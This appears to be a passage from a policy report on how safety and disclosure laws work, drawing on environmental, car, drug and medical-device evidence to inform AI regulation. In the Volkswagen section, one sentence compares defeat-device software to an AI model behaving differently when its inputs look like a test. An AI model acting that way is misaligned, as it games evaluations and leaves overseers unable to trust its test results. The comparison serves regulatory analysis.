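The figures are also self-reported. Bui says the public cannot check them and the government would find it extremely hard to do so, and the EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) found that reported releases rose in states that charged filing fees, perhaps because plants reported more fully. Penalties for failing to report were associated with lower reported releases only for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Some organisations do not report at all, including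 some sponsors of drug trials who have a legal duty to publish results.

Releases can also shift from air to water. At the refineries, toxic air emissions fell by about 40 per cent between 1988 and 1995, while toxic releases to water rose by 54 per cent. The shift was small, because air emissions fell by some 42 million pounds and water releases rose by less than 3 million, but a disclosure law that covered only air would not have revealed the rise in water releases.

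### What environmental impact assessment changes

The best-known assessment duty comes from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which applies to US federal agencies when they build, fund or approve major projects. By 2004, more than 100 countries had adopted some form of environmental impact assessment.

The US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to discuss ways to reduce environmental harm in reasonable detail, but not to adopt them. A developer wanted to build a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service had studied the likely harm to air quality and to a herd of mule deer and had described possible remedies, but it had no final plan to carry them out. A lower court had ruled that the Act required such a plan, and the Supreme Court reversed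 that ruling.

Even so, the Act can give agencies a reason to reduce harm, because doing so can spare them the cost and delay of a full environmental impact statement. An agency does not need to prepare one if it finds that a project will have no significant effects, and it can often reach that finding by committing to measures that reduce those effects. Opponents can also sue over an inadequate study and hold up the project. The Supreme Court weakened that threat in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), when it told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their studies.

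The best argument for assessment without a mitigation duty is that developers change their designs while they still can. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reviews research, mostly in Europe, on what assessments had changed. In the United Kingdom, designs changed in about half to two-thirds of cases. One study in the review, by Wood and Jones, covered 40 British projects. It found that 31 per cent changed only before the developer published its environmental statement, 16 per cent changed only afterwards, and about a third did not change at all.

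Most of the changes were modest. In another British study, 47 per cent of projects had minor changes and 11 per cent had major ones. A study of 18 European assessments classed three-quarters of the British changes as major, but it included only six British cases. Cashmore and colleagues conclude that assessment mainly fine-tunes designs and rarely affects basic choices such as location. These studies also lack a comparison group of similar projects without an assessment, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

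Assessment had even less influence on whether projects went ahead. In Wood and Jones's study, 35 per cent of planning officers said the assessment had considerable or substantial influence on their recommendations, but there was only one case where an officer thought the decision would have gone the other way without it. In 47 per cent of cases, officers thought it had made no difference to the decision. In the rest it had other benefits, such as providing information for setting conditions on the project.

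According to the review, such figures could understate the effect in two ways. Some developers may never propose a damaging project because they know an assessment would expose it, and a study of submitted projects would miss these cases. Assessment may also change the organisations that carry it out. In a Dutch study of 100 projects, researchers found indirect effects, such as greater expertise or a change in values, in 65 per cent of cases. This somewhat supports the idea that assessment duties build specialist knowledge. However, the finding is based on telephone interviews with people involved in the assessments, and Cashmore and colleagues warn that such people may overstate the influence of their work.

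### From recommendations to binding conditions

In England, the developer of a large quarry or waste site submits an environmental statement with its planning application. The statement describes measures to reduce the expected harm, but it does not bind the developer. The local planning authority can make a measure binding by attaching it to the permission as a condition or by putting it into a legal agreement with the developer, known as a planning obligation. If the developer breaches a condition, the authority can serve a notice on it.

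*Impact mitigation in environmental impact assessment* (Tinker, Cobb and colleagues, 2005) compared the measures proposed in environmental statements with the terms of the planning permissions for 40 approved projects in four counties in the East of England, from 1988 to mid-2003. Of 1,650 proposed measures, 42 per cent became conditions and 8 per cent became planning obligations. The other half had no binding force under the permission.

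Some of those measures may not have needed legal force. Developers often redesign a project after submitting the statement, which can make some measures irrelevant, and other pollution laws may already require others. Planning authorities also pick out the most important measures, because a condition for every one would be unmanageable. Tinker and colleagues did not rate how important each measure was or check whether developers carried out the measures that never became binding. Their finding that half had no legal force therefore does not mean that developers broke half of their promises.

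However, developers of quarries and waste sites proposed more measures over time, while authorities made no more of them binding. These were the only types of project with enough early cases to compare. The average statement before 1998 contained about 11 measures that never became binding, compared with about 21 from 1998 onwards. The number that became conditions stayed at about 17. The comparison covers only 25 projects, and the rules for assessments changed in 1999, so the cause is unclear.

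Planning authorities also imposed 638 conditions that did not come from the environmental statements. Some came from consultation with other bodies or from the authorities' standard lists. Much of the legal pressure to reduce harm therefore came from the permission process and would probably have existed without the developers' studies.

Vague promises are difficult to make legally binding. An English planning authority can require a project to proceed "in accordance with" its environmental statement only if the statement is very precise about its measures. A promise to "minimise noise where practicable" gives the authority little to enforce. Environmental management plans could help by setting out who will do what and when, but few developers in the study prepared one, perhaps because the law did not require it.

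### When assessment leads to mitigation

Cost is the clearest limit on what disclosure can achieve. Disclosure can lead a firm to repair a leak, but there is little sign that it leads firms to replace a production process at a loss. Chlorine manufacturers, for example, could replace old equipment with membrane cells, which pollute less but are expensive to install. Stavins and Miller found that plants reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory were no more likely than others to switch, or to close if they used the older technology. Rules on industries that bought chlorine, including paper mills, had more effect because they reduced demand and hastened the closure of older plants.

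If a measure costs the developer more than it returns, a study must be backed by some other legal power. Under the English planning system, an authority can refuse permission or attach conditions, and it can use the study to decide which conditions to set. The US Act leaves that power to other laws.

Information also has to reach people who can act on it. The refineries Bui studied responded far more clearly to state officials with targets than to investors, and OSHA's press releases improved workplaces only where unions were strong. Officials and unions could both make demands of the company, but to do so they need figures they can compare and trust. Reporting thresholds and unchecked self-reports make those figures harder to obtain.

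In a separate paper, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash accept that laws and programmes aimed at a firm's management can produce benefits, but doubt that the benefits are large or reliable enough for society to rely mainly on such measures for protection. Stavins and Miller consider planning duties useful when a strict standard would be costly and its benefits are still uncertain. A planning duty can then reduce some of the harm cheaply while officials learn whether the harm justifies a stronger rule.

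## The case that firms meet the letter of the rule and avoid the cost

Regulators rarely observe harm directly. They rely on laboratory results, monitor readings or auditors' reports, which a firm can sometimes improve for less than it would cost to reduce the harm. Sceptics expect firms to do this most often when safety measures are expensive. If they are right, legal duties are least reliable when firms most need outside pressure to act.

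### When changing the measurement is cheaper

Under the compliance condition at the start, a firm could either comply with the rule or breach it, but it can also game the rule. Suppose a carmaker must pass an emissions test or pay a penalty of 50. Cleaner engines would cost 10. Preparing special cars for the test would cost 2, with a one-in-ten chance that the regulator finds out and imposes a fine of 30, so gaming costs 5 on average. The carmaker games the test and saves an average of 5. If the engines had cost only 4, it would have installed them.

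Suppose a stricter limit raises the cost of clean engines to 20, and the special cars cost the same as before. Gaming then saves 15. Doubling the penalty for failing the test makes no difference, because the carmaker passes. The regulator has to catch the cheating more often or punish it more heavily. If the chance of detection rose to two in three, gaming would cost 22 on average and the carmaker would install the clean engines.

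Competition adds to the incentive to game the rules. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) model the European car market, where regulators limit carbon dioxide emissions. They estimate that such a policy roughly triples what a single carmaker gains by gaming when all its rivals are honest. Customers may not punish the carmaker either. Gaming misleads them about fuel use, but it also saves the carmaker money, some of which reaches buyers as lower prices. Buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by being misled under a wide range of assumptions, and the harm from the extra pollution falls mostly on other people.

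### Cars that passed the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. Official emissions tests took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these readings matched a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A similar problem arises when an AI model behaves differently because its inputs look like a test.

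The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and received a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

Carmakers also had less dramatic ways to improve their test results. They could tape over gaps in the bodywork, fit low-resistance tyres and choose a single well-prepared car for the test. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, estimates that exploiting such leeway in the test rules accounted for 5 percentage points of the gap between test results and real driving in 2002, and 24 points in 2014.

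The European Union's carbon dioxide standard for cars shows how much such avoidance mattered across an industry. The EU announced the standard in 2007 and made it fully binding in 2015. It limited the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars to 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight, and aimed to cut emissions by 18 per cent. A carmaker that stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed a penalty of about €1,280 per car, when the average car sold for €22,250.

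Official emissions fell by 14 per cent between 2007 and 2011, and most carmakers met the limit years early. They did not do this by selling smaller or less powerful cars. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert (2021) therefore asked whether the cars had really become more efficient. He compared official ratings with fuel use on the road, calculated from drivers' odometer readings and fuel purchases.

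After the 2007 announcement, the official ratings of comparable cars improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before. On the road, the improvement sped up by only about 0.7 points a year. Reynaert concludes that new technology explains about 30 per cent of the additional improvement and gaming about 70 per cent. This split applies only to the additional improvement, not to the whole 14 per cent fall. He had road data for only about a quarter of the car versions in his main sample.

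Many European countries also changed their car taxes after 2007, so the fall in ratings was not entirely due to the standard. To isolate the standard's effect, Reynaert simulated the market with and without it. In the simulation, the standard reduced actual emissions by 5 per cent instead of the intended 18, so it did change cars, but by much less than the official figures indicated.

Reynaert infers from the carmakers' choices that they expected lawsuits and lost reputation to cost less than honest compliance. They may have been wrong. The Volkswagen scandal showed that most European carmakers were breaking the limits on local pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, and several later faced claims in court.

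### Cleaner air on monitored days

The people responsible for pollution can also game a rule without tampering if they know when the pollution will be measured. US counties must keep airborne particles below federal limits. In 1993 the EPA estimated that monitoring a site cost about $41,000 a year if done daily and $21,000 if done every sixth day. To save money, it let many sites monitor every sixth day, and it published the dates in advance.

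*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Around sites that monitored the air one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and there was no six-day pattern around sites that monitored daily. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause.

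The gap of 1.6 per cent is small, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But it rose to more than 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution was close to the limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had been good. This fits the idea that the reward motivates the gaming. A county that fails the standard faces stricter rules for its polluters and risks losing federal approval for highway projects.

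Industry probably contributed to the gap. Large gaps were more common in areas with many wood product manufacturers. These firms pollute heavily and often have spare capacity, so they can presumably cut production for a day. Local governments may have contributed too. Zou found that officials across 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less.

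The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which examined the years 2014 to 2020, gives only partial support. Near sites that measured every third day, pollution was about 9 per cent higher when the monitor was off, but the results for the six-day schedule were inconclusive. Pollution was also about 4 per cent higher near daily monitors when they were off. A published schedule cannot explain the increase near daily monitors, because they have no scheduled days off.

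Air may be worse on unmonitored days at some sites because local agencies schedule maintenance for days when they expect dirty air. The EPA Office of Inspector General considered this a risk, but its analysis did not indicate deliberate wrongdoing at any particular site. The gaps could still change regulatory decisions. Of the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18 per cent would have gone from meeting the federal standard to failing it if the analysis had accounted for the gap.

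### Deadlines without fines

Some duties fall due when a company has little left to gain from meeting them. For example, a drugmaker whose product is already on sale has less reason to finish a promised study in children or publish a disappointing trial. It can miss the deadline and see whether anyone reacts, without needing to game the rule.

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry within one year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. It was unclear which trials the law covered until a clarifying rule took effect in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay.

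DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify whose results were due by 16 September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9 per cent) had reported on time, 964 had reported late, and 1,523 had not reported. The share reporting on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

When DeVito and colleagues published in January 2020, they knew of no fine and could find no public record of any enforcement under the 2017 rule. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by then. The FDA had told them that it aimed for voluntary compliance without legal action.

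These figures show what can happen when p, the chance of punishment, is close to zero. They are weaker evidence that high costs cause the breaches, because posting results costs far less than running a trial. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with only 31.4 per cent reported on time, and commercial pressure does not explain that. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-commercial sponsors had. Sponsors with many registered trials did much better than those with few, perhaps because they had staff and procedures for the task. Still, once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

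Sponsors eventually reported results for nearly two-thirds of the trials, although apparently no sponsor had paid a fine. An unenforced duty to report may therefore have some effect, but the study has no comparison group to show how many sponsors would have posted results anyway.

### Auditors who depend on the plants they check

A regulator that lacks inspectors can require firms to hire outside auditors. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has done this since 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

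The system was strict on paper. Auditors needed certification, could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements. Plants could also shop around for a lenient auditor, so an auditor who reported honestly risked losing customers. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them.

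In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different incentives would help. Working with the regulator, they studied all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen by lottery, moved to a new system for two years, while the rest stayed under the old one.

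| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeat a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, fees range from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

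To check the audits, engineers from independent colleges also took unannounced repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of their readings as just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, while only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

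The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the drop did not come only from attracting more honest people.

Honest reports also led plants to pollute less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Duflo and colleagues had reason to think the most extreme readings were genuine, but when they capped those readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard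 deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants that exceeded it by less than half. Better information changed conduct where a serious penalty was likely, but apparently not elsewhere.

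The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. However, the pay change applied to every plant under the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed to the jump.

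### Whether better design prevents gaming

Supporters of regulation reply that these are failures of measurement and enforcement, which better design can reduce. The Gujarat reform is their best evidence because it changed only the audits and kept the same limits and regulator. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, though their cost figure omits some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

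Researchers detected the gaming in each of these cases with a second measurement that firms could not easily influence, such as fuel purchases, satellite data or repeat samples. Regulators can do the same. The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that the EPA restrict access to its monitoring schedule and routinely compare its monitors with other pollution data, and the agency agreed to both.

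Regulators can also make missing data costly. Under the US Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, the EPA replaces missing readings with the highest recent value if a plant has too many gaps, so the plant gains nothing by switching off its monitor. According to a podcast from Resources, the programme has a very high rate of complete data because of this rule.

When firms can no longer game a rule, they and their customers have to pay for the safety measure. In Reynaert's simulation, a more realistic test would have forced carmakers to adopt costlier technology and raise their prices, but the larger cut in carbon dioxide would have left society better off overall. Under the weak test, the losses to carmakers and buyers exceeded the value of the carbon savings. The standard had a small net benefit only when Reynaert also counted side effects such as less local pollution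 and fewer accidents.

Authorities sometimes benefit from weaknesses in the measurements they are responsible for fixing. A European Parliament evaluation blamed car-making member states for the failure to police car tests. In 2017, the Texas environmental regulator gave a company readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to time its emissions. Oklahoma's regulator had given one of the company's plants similar access but withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

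Independent checks also need lasting funding. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money to pay the auditors, but a regulator could charge plants a compulsory fee instead. Plants could return to their old habits if the funding were cut. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor, so anyone designing audits of AI developers has few working models to copy.

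Even an auditor the firm did not choose can gain a financial interest in the result. In China, outside firms run cities' air monitors, and a city does not choose its firm. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) finds that cities gave contracts to the firms assigned to them, though not where the officials were 58 or older and had little prospect of promotion. Air pollution dropped around the time the contracts were signed, which may mean the firms had become more lenient. The Gujarat experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who checked the auditors might eventually have begun to collude with them.

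## The case that mandates can reduce safety or cost too much

Some economists object to safety rules even when firms obey them, because the people a rule protects may respond by taking more risks, or may have to do without a useful product. Compliance can also cost small firms proportionately more than large ones, and a rule that applies to the wrong company may lead another to spend less on safety.

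### Drivers who take more risks

In 1966 the United States adopted its first set of car safety regulations, which required seat belts and other protective equipment. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that people would keep driving as before, because a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less to lose by speeding. If new equipment halves the chance that a crash kills someone, but drivers crash twice as often, the number of deaths stays the same.

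In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* and an article, both published in 1975, Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number he expected from earlier trends. He concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out virtually all of the regulations' benefit. Somewhat fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased.

Most later studies found a smaller response. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited research in which seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protective effect of the equipment appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model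 with richer data and found little or no offset.

The Formula One study *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* is closer to Peltzman's result. It reports that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers gain far more from extra speed than commuters do.

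Laws that make people wear seat belts allow a better test than the 1966 regulations, because states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belt use reduced road deaths, though by significantly less than the government's road safety agency assumed. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis and extended it to 2019. Where police could stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5 to 9 per cent. If the laws had made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but the main estimates show no such increase. When Anderson and colleagues gave more populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed an increase in states that had moved from a weaker seat belt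 law to a stronger one, so riskier driving may have offset some of the benefit.

In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work". He said his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the response.

Something similar could happen with AI if a hospital buys a better-tested model and its doctors stop checking the model's advice. Judging by the car evidence, this would probably reduce the benefit of testing but not eliminate it. Safeguards against deliberate misuse would not prompt this response, because they do not protect the attacker.

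### New drugs that never reached patients

Before 1962, a US drug company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The FDA kept thalidomide off the US market under that law, but the scandal over the birth defects the drug caused in Europe helped a stricter law pass. The new law also required companies to prove that a drug worked, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over clinical tests.

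Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. But the annual count had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so some of the difference between the two averages may reflect a decline that began before the law.

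Peltzman therefore used data for 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model closely matched the decline before the law and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. The actual number was about 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law. A comparison with Britain gave this conclusion some support. The United States had introduced 13 per cent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but about half as many as Britain from 1966 to 1971.

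Patients lose nothing when a drug that would not have worked never reaches the market. Peltzman estimated the benefits patients lost from effective drugs that never appeared and compared them with the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The lost benefits were much larger than the savings, and the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

The model uses only 15 annual observations, which is little data for predicting the next eight years. Peltzman also left the law's effect on drug safety to a separate book, so the 5 to 10 per cent figure excludes any injuries that the stricter tests prevented.

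*Peltzman Revisited* examines more recent cases in which the FDA moved faster. A 2017 reform made it easier to approve generic drugs (cheaper copies of existing ones). More manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, and the paper finds that these benefits outweighed a loss of innovation. It also finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Both results support Peltzman's view that delay can be very harmful, but neither tests the 1962 requirement to prove that a drug works.

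The drug evidence is more relevant to proposals to license AI models than to California's SB 53, because that law does not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

### What happened when medical devices got lighter rules

If approval rules keep products off the market, relaxing them should bring more products in, and critics of the rules would expect little loss of safety. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, and each move is a chance to test these predictions. In a survey of mostly young companies, the average reported cost of bringing a device through the strictest process was $75 million, compared with $24 million for the middle one. For devices in the lowest class, companies generally need only to register the factory.

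*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types of medical device that the FDA moved down a regulatory class with similar types that it did not. The timing of the moves was hard to predict, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

| | Strict to moderate rules | Moderate to minimal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Patents filed | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but indistinguishable from zero in the preferred comparison |
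| Entry by new firms | Up 600%, from 0.1 firms a year | Up 72%, measured by patents |
| Price of procedures that use the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change overall, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71%, deaths probably down |
| Manufacturer's protection from lawsuits | Kept | Lost |

The results support the complaint that compliance costs favour established firms. After rules were relaxed from strict to moderate, the firms with the least experience of FDA approval submitted about 850 per cent more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50 per cent more. The smallest firms also had the largest increase in patents. A fixed cost of $24 million equals 24 per cent of annual sales for a firm that sells $100 million a year, but 0.24 per cent for one that sells $10 billion. SB 53 limits this problem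 by applying its heavier duties only to large developers.

The fall in injuries under minimal rules is more surprising. Rogers attributes it largely to litigation. In the 1990s, a company whose device was in the middle regulatory class could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with the FDA's rules. When the FDA moved the device to the lowest class, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Companies whose devices moved from strict to moderate rules kept the defence, and those devices did not become clearly safer.

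Two further findings fit this explanation. Safety improved more at large firms than at small ones, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy. Safety did not improve when the FDA relaxed rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had no such defence to lose. If Rogers is right, the reform made devices safer by replacing one legal pressure with another, so it is poor evidence for removing legal pressure altogether.

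The injury figures may also be unreliable. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Fiedler notes that the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports only in 1996, around the time many devices moved to minimal rules. The low counts before then are little help in judging whether the two groups of devices were equally safe. This problem could even explain the 2015 result, because by then the database had included those reports for years and this error would no longer have produced an apparent improvement. Rogers divided injuries by the number of procedures for 15 types of device, which corrects for how often doctors used a device but not for missing reports.

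Fiedler also doubts that the results would hold for other devices, since the FDA chose these for lighter rules. Rogers similarly limits the conclusion to established technologies. Rogers estimates that moving from strict to moderate rules improves safety only once a type of device has existed for about 30 years, and moving to minimal rules only after about 63. Before then, manufacturers and regulators may still be learning how a device fails. Frontier AI models are much younger than that, and developers replace them often.

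### AI products withheld from Europe

A company can avoid a rule by not selling where the rule applies, and it has reason to do so when compliance would cost more than the company earns there. Several companies have held AI products back from the European Union and cited regulation as the reason.

Google released its chatbot Bard in much of the world in May 2023, but not in the EU. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had not yet given it an assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after adding information and controls for users. The assessment duty delayed Bard's EU launch by about two months and apparently improved the product.

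In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It argued that the Act's requirement that Apple's products work with those of other companies could force it to weaken privacy and security. European iPhones received the features in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

Meta said in July 2024 that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta was concerned about how to train on Europeans' data under privacy law, not about the EU's new AI Act. Meta released such models that September under a licence that excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

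These cases show that large companies will delay or give up European sales. They are weaker evidence about frontier safety rules, because the disputes mainly concerned privacy and competition. The explanations also come from companies that wanted the rules changed. A company may have other reasons to launch late, such as translation or a shortage of computing power.

Withdrawing an AI model from a market protects the public there less than withdrawing a dangerous car does. If a developer withholds a model from Europe, a European hospital cannot use it, but an attacker elsewhere can still use it against the hospital.

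### Industry estimates of the cost

US industry groups have published large estimates of what AI laws cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws.

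Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumes that AI tools make workers 15 per cent more productive and that uniform rules would raise adoption among contractors by 20 per cent. Contractors would then be 3 per cent more productive. CCIA assumes they would pass the whole saving on to the government, which expects to spend $1.3 trillion on their services over ten years.

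The other $561 billion would come from taxes. CCIA takes a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US output by 1.5 per cent by 2035, and assumes that the government collects 17.3 per cent of the extra output. CCIA attributes the whole forecast gain to overriding state laws, which implies that AI would add nothing to the economy while those laws remained. Yet CCIA argues only that state laws would slow adoption. If they reduced the gain by a tenth, the lost tax would be about $56 billion.

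Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion. CCIA then changed its assumptions about productivity and growth. The estimated saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while the estimated tax gain rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure is based on CCIA's own assumptions and is not an independent estimate.

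Even a sound version of this estimate would not show what safety duties cost. It covers state AI laws of every kind, and Congress could override those laws while imposing duties of its own. It also leaves out any harm the laws prevent and any fall in compliance costs as firms gain experience.

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, another business lobby, reports that applying the requirements of Colorado's AI law nationwide could mean 92,000 fewer jobs if it slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17 per cent, and up to 713,000 fewer if it lowered productivity by 1 per cent. The totals depend heavily on which effect the forecaster assumes.

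### A safety floor that lowers safety

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. In the paper's model, the general developer acts first, each company can improve both safety and performance, and they share the revenue in a fixed proportion.

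This example is illustrative and leaves out performance. The general developer sets safety at a, which costs it a². The specialist raises safety to s, which costs it (s − a)². The product earns revenue of s, which the two companies split equally.

Without rules, the specialist gains half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It stops at 0.25, because adding more would cost more than the extra revenue. The general developer faces the same calculation and sets a = 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

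| Rule | General developer's safety level (a) | Final safety (s) | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.45 on the specialist alone | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Floor of 0.30 on the general developer alone | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Floors of 0.30 on the general developer and 0.60 on the specialist | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

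A floor of 0.45 on the specialist makes the product less safe than the 0.50 it reaches without the rule. The specialist must bring safety up to 0.45 even if the general developer does nothing, so the general developer spends nothing and still receives half the revenue. The specialist does all the work but still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market.

A floor below 0.375 would change nothing in this example, because the general developer would earn more by investing as before. A floor above 0.50 would raise safety, as long as both companies stayed in the market. A floor between those levels, slightly weaker than what the market already provides, would lower safety.

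Floors on both companies raise safety and both companies' profits. The companies could not reach this result through a promise alone. If the general developer raised its level to 0.30, the specialist would stop at 0.55, and the general developer would earn 0.185, less than it did at the start. With a floor on the specialist too, the general developer can be sure that the specialist will contribute its share.

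Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfire extends beyond these particular numbers. Some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety whenever costs have this quadratic form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without rules. Safety can fall even if the companies negotiate their shares of the revenue before they invest. In the model, a floor on the general developer alone never backfires. This argument is therefore not an objection to SB 53, which places its duties on frontier developers rather than on the firms that adapt their models.

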